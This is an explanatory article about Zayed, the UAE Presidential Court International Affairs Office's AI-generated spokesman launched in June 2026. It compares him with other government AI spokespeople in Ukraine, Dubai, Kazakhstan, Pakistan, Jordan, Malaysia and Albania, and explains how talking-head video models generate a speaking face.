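# Zayed, the AI-generated spokesman of the UAE Presidential Court's International Affairs Office

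## What the UAE announced in June 2026

Zayed is an AI-generated spokesman for the International Affairs Office at the Presidential Court of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The office launched him on 18 June 2026 to present its initiatives, priorities and international work. He is one of a growing number of AI spokespeople, computer-generated figures that institutions present as speaking for them. An AI spokesperson has at least an avatar, the figure that people see and hear, and a source for its words. That source may be a civil servant with a script, a language model (an AI system that produces text by predicting what comes next, as chatbots do) or a mixture of the two. The office has not said which of these supplies Zayed's words.

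The announcement went out through WAM, the state news agency. Aletihad's *International Affairs Office at UAE Presidential Court launches 'Zayed'* (2026) carried the English text at 17:50 that day. The business news site Zawya ran the release in full, and the Abu Dhabi Media Office, a government body, published a lightly reworded version on its site. Much of the short text concerns the UAE's ambitions in AI more than Zayed himself. The office wrote that he would communicate its "initiatives, strategic priorities, and global engagements" and "contribute to" its communications. The verb "contribute" suggests that he will add to the human press staff rather than replace them.

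Mariam bint Mohammed Almheiri, who heads the office, said that launching Zayed would improve the office's communication and create "deeper, more meaningful engagement with audiences across generations". She has also been chief executive of the investment group 2PointZero since January 2024, according to the World Economic Forum's *Mariam Mohammed Saeed AlMheiri*. In the release, the office also said it wants to engage younger people and broaden its reach, and it linked the launch to the UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031, the national plan for the technology. The office published no figures on its present audience and no target for a future one, so there is nothing yet to measure Zayed's success against.

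### The office he speaks for

The Presidential Court serves the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan. Its chairman is Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who is also a vice president and deputy prime minister. The Court's International Affairs Office runs international projects, chiefly in science, research and diplomacy. It also claims a "pivotal role" in the country's soft power, the ability to win influence abroad through attraction, without force or payment.

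The office's projects give a better idea of what Zayed might talk about. In 2024 Almheiri presented a polar research programme. Her office had developed it over the previous year with the foreign ministry, the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs, the weather service and Khalifa University, according to the National Centre of Meteorology's *Launch of Polar Research Project*. That November she received Bill Gates in Dubai for an update on agricultural innovation, as Aletihad reported in *Mariam Almheiri welcomes Bill Gates, unveils agricultural innovation project updates* (2024). The UAE and the Gates Foundation had together put $200 million into that work, which they announced at COP28, the UN climate conference that the UAE hosted in 2023. The office has also launched an AI project with the foundation, the Abu Dhabi Media Office reported. Almheiri has promoted AIM for Scale, a food and climate initiative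 dating from COP28, at an event that Zawya covered.

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs is a separate institution with its own minister, Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan, and it conducts relations with other states through the UAE's ambassadors. Six days before Zayed's launch, Sheikh Abdullah addressed those ambassadors at the close of their annual forum and spoke of partnerships that promote security, development and prosperity, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Abdullah bin Zayed Reaffirms UAE Commitment to Strengthening International Partnerships* (2026). The International Affairs Office uses some of the same vocabulary, and the two bodies work together, as they did on the polar project. But the ministry ordinarily handles the UAE's position on a war, a treaty or sanctions, and nothing in the release gives Zayed a part in stating it.

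Much of the press described his role as larger than that. The National, an English-language daily in Abu Dhabi, reported that the UAE government had unveiled a spokesman, and called him a "remarkably lifelike government representative". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, in *UAE Introduces AI-Generated Spokesperson for International Outreach*, wrote that he would convey the office's "policy positions", though the office itself had mentioned only strategic priorities. The difference affects how much authority his words have. Zayed expresses the position of one office at the Presidential Court, and is a government spokesman only in the loose sense that this office is part of the state.

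### The government programme behind the launch

The 2031 strategy aims to make the UAE a global hub for AI, advanced technologies and new kinds of government service. This ambition dates back to at least 2017, when the country appointed a minister of state for AI, one of the first such posts in the world. It has since funded its own research, including language models from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. TechPlugged, in *UAE Presidential Court’s International Affairs Office Launches ‘Zayed’, an AI-Powered Spokesperson*, treated the new spokesman as a continuation of that policy in the "symbolic terrain" of official communications.

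Earlier in 2026 the government set a more concrete target of moving 50% of its sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. These agents carry out multi-step tasks with some independence, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers questions. In April the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, added AI to the name of the Ministerial Development Council, which is now called the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. It supervises plans to spread AI through federal operations and reviews the policies and laws that federal bodies submit, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*. Sheikh Mansour chairs both the council and the Presidential Court, which houses Zayed's office.

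On 13 May the council reviewed how ready the ministries were to adopt agents, according to Sharjah 24's *Mansour bin Zayed chairs AI Council meeting in Abu Dhabi* (2026). A week later more than 400 ministers, officials and other participants attended a retreat on the programme, according to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat* (2026). By the time of Zayed's launch the first agents were working in tax auditing, procurement, customer service and technical support, The National reported, and the government planned to train 80,000 of its workers, including ministers, to use such tools. Sheikh Mohammed had also just approved a new Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, which reports to the cabinet.

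Also in June, the government gave 50 federal bodies 90 days, until September, to put an agentic service into operation. Each body had to select a suitable service, design how it would work with agents and then build it. Middle East AI News' *UAE Presidential Court launches AI agent as new 'spokesperson'* reports these details and presents Zayed as part of the same movement.

In its release, the office linked Zayed to the 2031 strategy and to the country's investment in AI generally, but did not mention agents, the 50% target or the 90-day task. Journalists covered Zayed alongside the agent programme, which was reasonable given the timing. But Zayed presents an office's work, so he is an awkward fit for a programme about handing over procedures such as tax audits, and the government has not indicated that it counts him towards the target.

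### What the office left out

The release gave very little detail about how Zayed works. The office named no company or team as his maker and identified none of the models that generate his face, voice or text. It also did not list his languages, although its audience is largely abroad. Dubai Municipality had launched its own AI spokesman the day before, and its *Saeed, AI-powered digital persona launched* (2026) specified Arabic and English. TechPlugged pointed out at the time that the International Affairs Office had not specified what form Zayed takes.

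More importantly, the office also did not say who writes and who approves Zayed's words, or whether the public can ask him questions. A partner such as the Gates Foundation would presumably want to know whether an official had cleared Zayed's description of a joint project. The answer depends on which of two quite different arrangements the office has chosen.

The simpler arrangement is scripted use. Someone writes a text, someone with the authority to approve it does so, software turns it into speech and a moving picture, and the office publishes the video. The avatar adds a face and a voice to a statement that could have gone out on paper. An editor can catch mistakes in the text before the video is published.

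In conversational use, a person types or speaks a question, a language model composes an answer, and the avatar speaks it. The institution can decide beforehand which documents the model should rely on and which subjects it should decline, but it cannot review each answer before the questioner hears it. It also cannot control what people ask about, which may include matters that belong to the foreign ministry. People can record an unfortunate answer and share it.

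The two uses differ in when the text becomes final. If a language model drafts a statement and an official approves it before the software makes the video, the use is still scripted. So the phrase "AI-powered", which the office uses throughout, could mean that a model answers questions or only that software draws the face.

For now, the safer assumption is that Zayed will deliver scripted messages, though the release does not settle the matter. The office wrote of delivering "content and strategic messaging", which is one-way language, but it also promised public engagement and called Zayed an "intelligent, dynamic, and accessible communications platform", which would suit a figure that answers questions. The choice of channel may be better evidence than the wording. A conversational spokesman needs a place where people can reach him, and Middle East AI News noted at the launch that the office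 had not yet shared a public link. The only address in the release is the office's Instagram account, @iaogov. Conversation is possible there through private messages, but institutions mainly use Instagram to publish pictures and short videos.

### What the press added

Some reports went further than the release. An hour after the English text appeared, the Dubai news site Emirates 24/7 published *UAE launches AI-powered 'Zayed' spokesperson to transform government communication* (2026), which claimed that Zayed would provide "real-time, interactive and intelligent communication". Taken literally, "real-time" means conversational use, because a script approved in advance cannot answer anybody in real time. The article credits WAM, but the official English text has no such sentence. The rest of the article closely paraphrases the release, with a few additions, such as a promise of greater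 transparency, and it reads like a newsroom's reworking. WAM may conceivably have sent out a second, fuller version, but none has been found.

The word "interactive" is better sourced. It also appears in Fast Company Middle East's *UAE Presidential Court launches AI spokesperson ‘Zayed’ to lead digital communications*, and it has a basis in WAM's Arabic text, which ran in Emarat Al Youm's *مكتب الشؤون الدولية في ديوان الرئاسة يطلق شخصية "زايد" متحدثاً رقمياً* (2026). Where the English has a "dynamic" format, the Arabic has a style that is *tafa'uli*, the usual word for interactive. This is the strongest official hint that Zayed might hold conversations, though not a very strong one. A few lines later, Almheiri's statement has the related noun *tafa'ul* where the English has "engagement", so the adjective may mean little more than "engaging". A smaller difference is that Almheiri singles out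 younger generations in the Arabic but speaks of all generations alike in the English.

In *AI-powered Zayed will communicate UAE Presidential Court initiatives, global engagements*, Gulf News called him a platform that would "engage with audiences" and wrote that the office had launched him to explore using AI in its communications. This makes the project sound like a trial, but the office had announced "a new approach" without any such tentative language.

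The term "AI agent" comes from Middle East AI News, which used it in its headline and throughout its report. The site itself describes the agents in the government programme as carrying out tasks and multi-step workflows. Nobody at the office has claimed that Zayed does this. The site discloses that it used AI to help write and edit the article, and it follows the agent programme closely, so the term may have carried over from that coverage. Readers who take it literally will picture a system that acts on its own, but there is no evidence that Zayed does.

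Middle East AI News also reported that Zayed is named after Sheikh Zayed bin Sultan Al Nahyan, the founder and first president of the UAE. *UAE Deploys AI-Generated Spokesperson in Digital Government Push* (The Middle East Observer, 2026) reported the same six days after the launch. No official source has confirmed it. The office's English release gives no reason for the name, and Almheiri's statement does not mention the founder in either language. Few Emiratis could hear the name in an announcement from the Presidential Court without thinking of the founder. He was the father of the current president, the Presidential Court's chairman and the foreign minister, whose names all include "bin Zayed" ("son of Zayed"). But Zayed is also a common given name in the country. The name's origin has some practical importance because the UAE has rules on AI images of its national symbols, though none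 of the launch reports suggests that the avatar was made to look like the founder.

### Since the launch

Searches from July 2026 onwards turn up no news reports of Zayed appearing in a video or at an event, giving an interview or communicating with a member of the public. It is also unknown which languages he speaks. The National, Gulf News and Emirates 24/7 quoted Almheiri but not Zayed in their coverage of the launch.

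This is not strong evidence of inactivity. The office told people to follow it on Instagram, where newspapers could easily miss short videos, and no press report describes what the account has carried since June. The office works on polar science and farm innovation, which newspapers don't cover every week.

On 19 July 2026, a month after the launch, the Arabic edition of Aletihad again reported that the office was launching its digital spokesman, in *مكتب الشؤون الدولية في ديوان الرئاسة يطلق المتحدث الرقمي «زايد»* (2026). The wording is almost the same as in the newspaper's original report, *مكتب الشؤون الدولية في ديوان الرئاسة يطلق المتحدث الرقمي "زايد* (2026), but the July article is longer, at 287 words against 224. The office may have made a second announcement, perhaps to mark Zayed's first real use. But the newspaper probably ran the old story again in a fuller form, since the June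 statement had reached three news outlets within an hour and no other outlet appears to have reported a launch in July.

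## Other official AI spokespeople and how they fared

There is almost no public record of what Zayed has done since June 2026, so the experience of other governments is the best available guide to how such a figure might perform. Like Zayed, six other figures speak for public bodies, two in Dubai and one each in Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Jordan. Malaysia has tried an AI copy of its serving prime minister, and Albania has tried a virtual minister. Governments have said a good deal about whom these figures represent, less about who supplies their words and whether they answer questions, and very little about their results.

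### Victoria Shi, the closest precedent

Ukraine's Ministry of Foreign Affairs launched Victoria Shi on 1 May 2024 to speak for its consular service, which helps Ukrainians abroad. Her job was to inform journalists about accidents, emergencies and the consuls' work. The idea came from Dmytro Kuleba, then the foreign minister. He wanted to save the ministry time and resources so that diplomats could concentrate on helping citizens, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *MFA launches AI to inform on consular issues* (2024). He also said that wartime required the use of AI. Her surname abbreviates *shtuchnyi intelekt*, the Ukrainian for artificial intelligence.

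Consular news was a sensitive subject because Ukraine had suspended consular services a week earlier for men of fighting age living abroad. VOA's *Ukraine unveils AI-generated foreign ministry spokesperson* pointed out that these men now had to go home for their paperwork and risk the draft.

The ministry's press service told the news agency AFP that people wrote and verified the spokeswoman's statements and that AI helped to generate only the picture, VOA reported. The ministry modelled her face and voice on the singer Rosalie Nombre and put a QR code on each video so that viewers could check it against a text on the ministry's site.

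It is unclear whether Ukraine's AI spokesperson answered questions. Furlong's *Ukraine's AI Spokesperson* presents an interview with her for the broadcaster RFE/RL, and the ministry published replies in her name to questions from the media. *AI representative of Foreign Ministry reports that she was invented by Kuleba*, from Ukrainian News Agency, quotes one reply that describes her as "the first digital diplomat in the world". Another reply describes her job as routine work, such as reading official statements, so that human staff have more time for journalists. Since the ministry had said that people wrote her statements, its staff probably wrote these replies too, and reporters with follow-up questions still had to find a human press officer.

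The ministry never meant her to replace those officers, and it said she was no substitute for its official spokesperson. That post was vacant because Oleh Nikolenko had left and his successor was still going through official checks.

Between May and October 2024 the ministry published 11 of her comments, about one every two weeks. The last, on a road accident in Poland, appeared on 10 October according to Ukrainian News Agency's *AI did not work* and on 11 October according to dev.ua's *During the implementation of the project*. The ministry then stopped using her. It gave an explanation when Ukrainian News Agency asked for one, apparently in January 2026. The ministry wrote that the project "did not receive the expected interest from media representatives" and linked this to the decline in her use.

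Lack of interest is a plausible reason. Dev.ua reported that the ministry had intended the videos mainly for television journalists. Broadcasters usually want an official on screen who can take follow-up questions, and newsrooms that only need the facts can get them faster from the written version. But the ministry released only one clip a fortnight, hardly enough for newsrooms to get used to the source, which may partly explain the low interest. Kuleba also left office in early September 2024, about five weeks before her last comment, and a project like this often depends on the person who wanted it. The ministry did not mention his departure in its reply.

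Shi got attention at first, though some of it had little to do with consular news. Ukrainian News Agency reported that social media users argued over the colour of her skin.

The ministry also said it had spent no budget money on her. Two non-governmental organisations, The Game Changers and Nazovni Tech, built her, and Nombre took part for free. Staff still had to write and check each text, presumably on their ordinary salaries. The ministry could abandon her easily because it had no investment to write off.

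Like Shi, Zayed speaks for one office with international work, and quite possibly reads from scripts. But their intended audiences differ. The Ukrainian ministry needed journalists to pick up Shi's clips, whereas Zayed's office can reach the public directly on Instagram and might get what it wants even if journalists ignore him completely.

### Two figures in Dubai

Dubai had two AI figures before Zayed appeared. In July 2025 Digital Dubai, the body that runs the city's digital transformation, announced a virtual "Emirati Family" to make people more aware of digital services. The first member was "The Girl", who wears a modern take on traditional Emirati dress. She made her debut in a short video on social media, where she invited viewers to choose her name from Dubai, Mira and Latifa. Digital Dubai promised to add a father, a mother and a brother later.

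The family speaks for Digital Dubai, which did not say who writes the characters' lines, only that AI and "advanced data technologies" power them. It called the family interactive several times, but the only interaction it described was the vote on the name. This is a reason for caution about the Arabic word for "interactive" in Zayed's announcement, since another UAE government body had already used the English word for a video with a poll. Like Zayed's office, Digital Dubai published neither a target nor a starting figure.

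Dubai Municipality disclosed far more about Saeed. It dated its announcement 14 June 2026, four days before Zayed's launch, but did not post the text on its site until 17 June. Saeed speaks for the municipality in Arabic, English, Urdu and Chinese. He wears national dress, and his name is associated with happiness. The municipality said that he would rely on its official data and could appear at press conferences and community events, in videos, on its website and on social media.

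Some of Saeed's work can be scripted, such as announcing a new park or running a seasonal campaign. But he is also supposed to answer frequently asked questions, and employees can ask him about internal procedures. The municipality also plans to put him in its Hayakom customer service centres to answer enquiries about all its services. Seyed Ismail Al Hashimi, the acting head of its corporate support services, said this would happen "during the coming period" but gave no date.

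The municipality has not explained how Saeed turns its data into answers. Software could pick from replies that officials approved in advance, which would be enough for frequently asked questions. A language model could also write a new answer each time, which would suit the varied enquiries at a service centre better. The municipality did not name a supplier or a model, or say what happens when Saeed gets something wrong.

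Saeed's work is much easier to judge than Zayed's, which covers polar research and agricultural partnerships. Someone who asks Saeed when a park closes or which permit they need will soon find out whether the answer was right, and the municipality can count the complaints. The announcement included no complaint counts because it came out at his launch.

### Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Jordan

If journalists neglected Shi because she could not take questions, a spokesperson who can take them might do better. Kazakhstan's Jibek is the nearest thing to a test. Her maker, the company Pitch Avatar, writes in *AI Avatar as Press Secretary for the Ministry of Digital Development* that the digital press secretary presented the ministry's annual results at a year-end briefing in December and answered journalists' questions. The company does not give the year. It began working with the government in September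 2024, so the briefing might have been that December, but it also calls its client the Ministry of AI and Digital Development, a name that Kazakhstan adopted only in September 2025.

Ministry officials supplied presentation materials, scripts and prepared questions and answers for Jibek, and Pitch Avatar built her knowledge base from them. The company then tested her in Kazakh and Russian and compared her answers with official information. At the briefing, she appeared during the ministry's presentation, and journalists could question her in a break. This was a trial alongside an ordinary briefing, and ministry staff were presumably still available.

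Pitch Avatar reports that Jibek received over 100 inquiries from international journalists, answered with "100% accuracy" and drew overwhelmingly positive feedback. The company sells these avatars, and the page that makes the claims ends by offering one to the reader. It does not say who checked the answers or what counted as a mistake. Even if every answer was right, about 100 is a small sample for a claim of complete accuracy, since a system that gets 2% of its answers wrong has about a 13% chance of answering 100 questions without an error. It is also unclear how a session held during a break produced questions from "different time zones", unless the avatar stayed online afterwards.

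The number of inquiries is more interesting than the accuracy figure. If it is roughly right, some journalists will talk to an AI press officer at an event, though they may only be trying out something new. The difficulty with Shi was getting journalists to come back over several months, and Pitch Avatar gives no figures for repeat use.

Pakistan's Ministry of Information Technology and Telecommunication introduced an avatar named Laila at a government event some time before June 2026. According to Daily Ausaf's *Pakistan’s first official AI Avatar ‘Laila’ launched*, the avatar converses with users, helps with educational modules and provides language services. The newspaper does not report which documents or models Laila's answers come from, or whether an official checks them.

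Laila's role is also wider and vaguer than a spokesperson's. Shaza Fatima Khawaja, the IT minister, presented her as more than a symbol of the government's plans for AI, which include teaching AI skills to a million people by 2030. The government also wants to put avatars on public digital platforms to answer inquiries faster, so Laila may be mostly a demonstration, and later avatars may do the useful work. Daily Ausaf gives no figures on her use.

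Jordan followed on 3 September 2026 with Farah, who speaks for the whole government. Mohammad Al-Momani, the minister of government communications, announced her in a post on X, according to Jordan News' *Government Launches Digital Spokesperson "Farah"*. He said the service would help explain decisions and policies and give citizens access to information. Al-Momani is also the government's official spokesperson, so Farah joins a human who already does the job. He called her a "service", which might mean people can ask her questions, but neither Jordan News nor Gulf News describes anyone doing so or reports who writes her words.

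People reacted immediately, mostly with jokes. Gulf News reported that one user told Farah, who appeared as a robot-like woman and whose name means joy, "I can see artificial sadness in your eyes". Another proposed the surname Al-Sanaye'a, a pun on the Arabic for something manufactured. Some people asked why she wore no hijab. Others, in what sounds like a dig at the government, suggested renaming her Rashida, Naziha or Sharifa, which mean roughly sensible, honest and honourable.

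Gulf News treated the jokes as light-hearted, and they spread the news of her launch. But they were about her looks and name, much as the early argument about Shi had been about her skin. Using a face to deliver government statements invites people to discuss its appearance. Some users also joked about whether anyone would now listen more closely to the government, a fair question that the launch coverage could not answer.

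### A copied prime minister and a virtual minister

Zayed is an invented person, but Malaysia copied its prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim. The avatar, PMX AI, mimics his voice and appearance. The X is the Roman numeral for ten, because Anwar is the country's tenth prime minister. He called it "a digital extension of myself" in a two-and-a-half-minute AI-generated film showing many versions of him, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Can AI avatars bring politicians and citizens closer?*. He argued that no leader can be everywhere at once. A copy like this is much riskier than an invented spokesman, because people will attribute its mistakes to a living politician.

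PMX AI was a conversational system that Malaysians could message on WhatsApp from 18 July 2026. Before the launch, The Straits Times' *Malaysia PM Anwar to debut an AI double* (2026) reported that it had learned from Anwar's writings, his speeches and his government's policy record, and would answer on its own in English and Malay. There were also plans for it to help people renew licences, find jobs and choose courses. CNA's *Meet PMX.AI* (2026) reported that its maker, the Malaysian company Zetrix AI, said it would also listen to voters' concerns and gather "ground sentiment". That makes it a tool for learning what voters think as well as for informing them.

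Marketing-Interactive reported that the media intelligence firm CARMA counted 2,789 online mentions and more than 154,000 engagements soon after the launch. Nearly two-thirds of the conversations were positive and only 6% were negative, and people aged 18 to 34 drove most of the discussion. But these figures measure reactions to an announcement and a superhero-style film, and many of the neutral comments came from people trying to find out how the avatar worked and whether they could use it.

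The chatbot was offline by the evening of 19 July. Wong (2026), in *PMX AI goes offline a day after launch*, reported that users had been sharing unusual responses from it. SAYS's *PMX AI Temporarily Taken Offline* called the screenshots "purported", and some may have been fakes. Anyone who wrote to the number received a message that PMX AI would be "back shortly" after an upgrade. BusinessToday's *PMX AI Avatar Undergoing Upgrades, Says Anwar* (2026) reported that on 28 July Anwar said work was continuing and "I only just tried it". If he meant that he had not tried it before the launch, thousands of members of the public may have had access to it before he used it.

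The bot was still offline two months later. *Error 404* (Kamarulzaman and Morden, 2026) reported on 21 September that the shutdown came after users got the bot to respond in unintended ways. The government had mentioned only upgrades. Anwar's party, PKR, had reportedly initiated the project, and Zetrix, which runs online services for the road transport and immigration departments, had built it. Zetrix declined to comment on the terms, and neither party leaders nor the prime minister's office replied.

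PMX AI had Anwar's face and explained government policy, but it apparently came from his party, which leaves some doubt about whom it spoke for. Sum Dek Joe, a policy spokesperson for the political group Bersama, told Kamarulzaman and Morden that such a chatbot was not inherently wrong. He objected that a big government contractor had built it for a ruling party without disclosing the cost or who paid, which tends to "blur the line between the public office and the political party".

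Other politicians have still introduced AI avatars since the outage. In October 2026, the IT minister of the Indian state of Telangana unveiled one that talked to young people in English and Telugu, according to Rediff's *Telangana's AI Minister Engages Gen Z At DevFest* (2026).

Albania's Diella has a grander title than any of the others. It began in 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's platform for public services. According to Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, the national agency for the information society, AKSHI, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and the government then made it a minister. Its new task was to help fight corruption in public spending. While a spokesperson explains what others have decided, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as part of the government itself, which is a much larger claim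 to authority.

*Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) reports that she spoke for three minutes from two large screens on 18 September 2025 and declared that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". Opposition members banged on their tables, and the session ended after 25 minutes. They believed that the government would use her to hide corruption, but did not explain how. Semini does not report who wrote the speech. In her earlier job as an assistant on the website, she responded to users and helped them with about a million digital inquiries and documents. That is the most substantial usage figure for any of these spokespeople, but it does not cover her work as minister.

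A year later, the leaders of AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, were under criminal investigation. 24 Orë's *OCCRP* summarised an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists. Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors suspect AKSHI's leaders of rigging tenders, and the wider criminal inquiry also concerns bribes and links to a criminal group. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* noted the irony on Diella's first anniversary. These allegations are against people at the agency, but a story that Diella herself was corrupt also spread in the Ukrainian press. dev.ua traced it to a satirical publication.

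Rama has kept Diella. On 25 September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that his government had created her to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, and he presented her as another Albanian first, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). Neither the speech as Zëri reported it nor the anniversary coverage gives a figure for corruption that she has prevented. Prosecutors are investigating the agency that built her, which does not prove that the software is faulty but makes it hard for the government to ask people to trust her as an anti-corruption minister.

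### Many firsts and few results

At least five of the eight launches came with a claim to be first. Ukraine's ministry said it was using a digital spokesperson "for the first time in history". Digital Dubai announced the "first-ever" virtual Emirati family, and Daily Ausaf reported Pakistan's first official avatar. Rama made a similar claim for Albania. Dubai Municipality called Saeed "the first AI-powered virtual spokesperson" in its headline but only "its first" in the opening sentence. Most of these claims can be true together because each covers a narrow category, but none of them shows whether anyone found the figure useful.

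Of the eight institutions, only Ukraine's ministry has publicly explained how its spokesperson's work ended, and it did so because a news agency asked. The figures for Jibek come from her seller, Pitch Avatar, and Malaysians learned what had happened to PMX AI when it stopped answering. The table lists the cases in order of launch, using the later of two possible dates for Jibek.

| Figure | Speaks for | Source of the words | Answers questions? | Known result |
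|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria Shi, Ukraine, May 2024 | The foreign ministry's consular service | Ministry staff | Not live; the ministry published replies in her name | 11 comments by October 2024, then dropped |
| Emirati Family, Dubai, July 2025 | Digital Dubai | Not disclosed | "Interactive", but the launch offered only a vote on a name | None in the launch announcement |
| Diella, Albania, minister from September 2025 | The Albanian government, as a "minister" | Not disclosed for her speech | Yes, as an assistant on e-Albania | About a million inquiries and documents in her earlier role; her makers are under investigation |
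| Jibek, Kazakhstan, December 2024 or 2025 | The digital ministry | A knowledge base of ministry material | Yes, from journalists | Over 100 inquiries and no errors, according to her maker |
| Laila, Pakistan, before June 2026 | The IT ministry | Not disclosed | Yes, according to Daily Ausaf | None in the launch report |
| Saeed, Dubai, June 2026 | Dubai Municipality | Official municipal data | Yes, for common questions; service centres planned | None in the launch announcement |
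| PMX AI, Malaysia, July 2026 | Anwar Ibrahim | A model trained on his speeches, writings and policies | Yes, on WhatsApp | Offline after about a day and still offline on 21 September 2026 |
| Farah, Jordan, September 2026 | The Jordanian government | Not disclosed | Unclear | Jokes at the launch; no figures on use |

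## How a lifelike speaking figure is generated

Zayed's makers have not published their method. The picture of him in The National's *Meet Zayed, the AI-generated UAE government spokesman set to spread country's message* (2026) is a still from WAM, so it doesn't show how he moves or sounds. But researchers have described in detail how to make a figure like him, usually in four steps: choosing a face, turning text into speech, turning the speech into movement of the lips, face and hands, and rendering the result as video. Many recent systems use a single model for the last two steps.

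### The face and the voice

The makers can either invent a face or film a real person. To invent one, a designer or an image generator produces a portrait, and a single picture can be enough to animate. *Runway Characters* (Agarwal, Andeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service that can animate any one image, from a photorealistic person to a cartoon mascot.

If a portrait shows a closed mouth, the software has to make up the teeth, and it tends to give everyone similar ones. For *Beyond Lip Sync* (2026), nineteen raters compared videos from eight systems with a real recording of each person. They preferred the paper's own system, which uses extra pictures of the person's mouth, for realism, lip synchrony and likeness. An invented spokesman has no real teeth to match, but viewers may notice if his teeth change from one video to the next.

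Filming a person captures much of what a portrait lacks. According to Даньшина's *Meet «Victoria»*, Victoria Shi's makers filmed a real person, presumably the singer Rosalie Nombre, from different angles and had her read a text. The work took about a month. Roman Lansky, co-founder of the technology company Strimco, estimated that it could have cost $5,000 to $10,000 and thought that training Victoria would take about 1,000 recordings of the foreign ministry's spokespeople. Systems that start from one image no longer need such a collection, at least for the face.

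Next, speech synthesis software turns text into a sound recording. It writes out figures and abbreviations as words, predicts how each word sounds and generates audio in a chosen voice, which may be a copy of a real person's. Ukraine's ministry was already using AI to voice official messages in French, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic when it launched Shi, Даньшина reported. The usual faults are mispronounced names, misread figures and stress on the wrong word. Because the later steps follow the sound, these faults also affect the picture. For example, if the voice mispronounces a minister's name, the lip movements will match the mispronunciation.

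### Movement and rendering

Early systems changed little of the picture. Wav2Lip redrew only the mouth to fit new audio, and SadTalker predicted the expression and head position of a 3D face model. Later models such as EMO generated the whole moving portrait directly from sound, and VLOGGER added the upper body and hands, according to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video research.

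AVTR-1, an open system from Avaturn Live, still keeps movement separate from rendering, which makes it easier to see what each step does. *AVTR-1* (Kravtsov, Ziganshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a movement model that takes short stretches of sound and outputs 42 numbers for each frame. Three give the head's rotation, and the other 39 describe the brows, eyes and mouth. A second program bends a stored portrait to match these numbers, draws the face and pastes it back into the full picture. The figure cannot gesture, since none of the numbers describes its hands.

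Hands are harder because, as Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *OmniHuman-1*, the sound of speech relates mainly to facial expression and hardly at all to body pose. Their model, from the Chinese company ByteDance, generates video with gestures directly from a recording and a reference picture, so it has to learn from examples which hand movements usually accompany speech. Some trial versions got the fingers wrong, or made gestures so frequent and strong that the picture blurred.

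Viewers can also detect a timing mismatch once the sound runs 45 milliseconds (ms) ahead of the picture or 125 ms behind it, according to a broadcasting standard that Agarwal and colleagues cite. At 24 frames per second, 45 ms is just over one frame.

Rendering has its own faults, and some get worse as a video goes on. The face may slowly turn into somebody else's, the background may change colour, or the picture may flicker. Long videos are especially prone to this because the model makes them in pieces, each continuing from the last, so small errors carry over from one piece to the next.

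### How a model turns noise into video

Most current systems render with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a video remains. To reduce computation, the model works on a compressed version of the video, and a decoder turns the result back into pictures. OmniHuman-1 and many other models learn to remove the noise by a method called flow matching.

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Live Avatar*, set out the standard version. The training software takes a real clip and mixes it with noise:

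$$x_t = (1 - s_t)\,x_0 + s_t\,x_T$$

The model sees the mixture and tries to predict the difference between the noise and the clip. Training adjusts the model to make this error as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,x_T,\,t}\left[\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t, t, c) - (x_T - x_0)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

- $x_0$ is the real clip in compressed form, and $x_T$ is random noise of the same size.
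- $t$ is the step in the noising process, and $s_t$ is the share of noise at that step, from 0 (a clean clip) to 1 (pure noise). $x_t$ is the resulting mixture.
- $c$ is the guidance, which for a speaking figure includes the audio and the reference picture.
- $v_\theta$ is the model's prediction, and $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the model.
- $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ adds up the squares of all the errors, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over many clips, noise samples and steps. $\mathcal{L}$, the loss, is the result.

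If one value in the clip is 0.8 and the noise at that point is −0.4, mixing half of each gives 0.2. Given 0.2, the model should output −1.2, the noise minus the clip. Subtracting half of −1.2 from 0.2 gives the original 0.8.

To make a new video, the model starts from pure noise, with no original clip to recover. It predicts how the noise differs from a finished video, removes part of that difference and predicts again. The early predictions are vague because many different videos could match the same noise, but they get sharper as a face forms. The guidance narrows the possibilities. For example, a recording of the sound "m" calls for closed lips, and the reference picture indicates whose lips to generate.

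OmniHuman-1 generates each frame using the sound from that moment and from just before and after it. The reference picture passes through the same network as the video, so the model can match every part of a new frame to it. The software can also exaggerate the influence of the sound. Lin and colleagues found that too much exaggeration gave people pronounced wrinkles, while too little made their lips match the sound less well, so they started with a strong setting and reduced it as the visual noise cleared.

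### How good the results are

Researchers usually score lip movement with SyncNet, a separate network that estimates how well mouth and sound match. A higher confidence score means a better match. Another network scores identity by comparing the generated frames with the reference picture, and a score of 1 means a perfect match.

To train OmniHuman-1, Lin and colleagues collected 18,700 hours of video of people, but only 13% showed lips and poses clearly enough for the model to learn from sound and pose. They used the rest to teach it how people move in general. On videos showing the upper half of the body, OmniHuman-1 scored 7.44 for lip synchrony, compared with 6.63 for CyberHost, the best earlier system in the comparison. In a blind test, 20 people judged 50 samples from versions trained on different mixtures of the material. About 70% of the overall votes went to the version trained on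 an even mixture and 18% to the one trained only on the clearest material. This supports the choice of training data, but the test didn't include rival systems or footage of real people.

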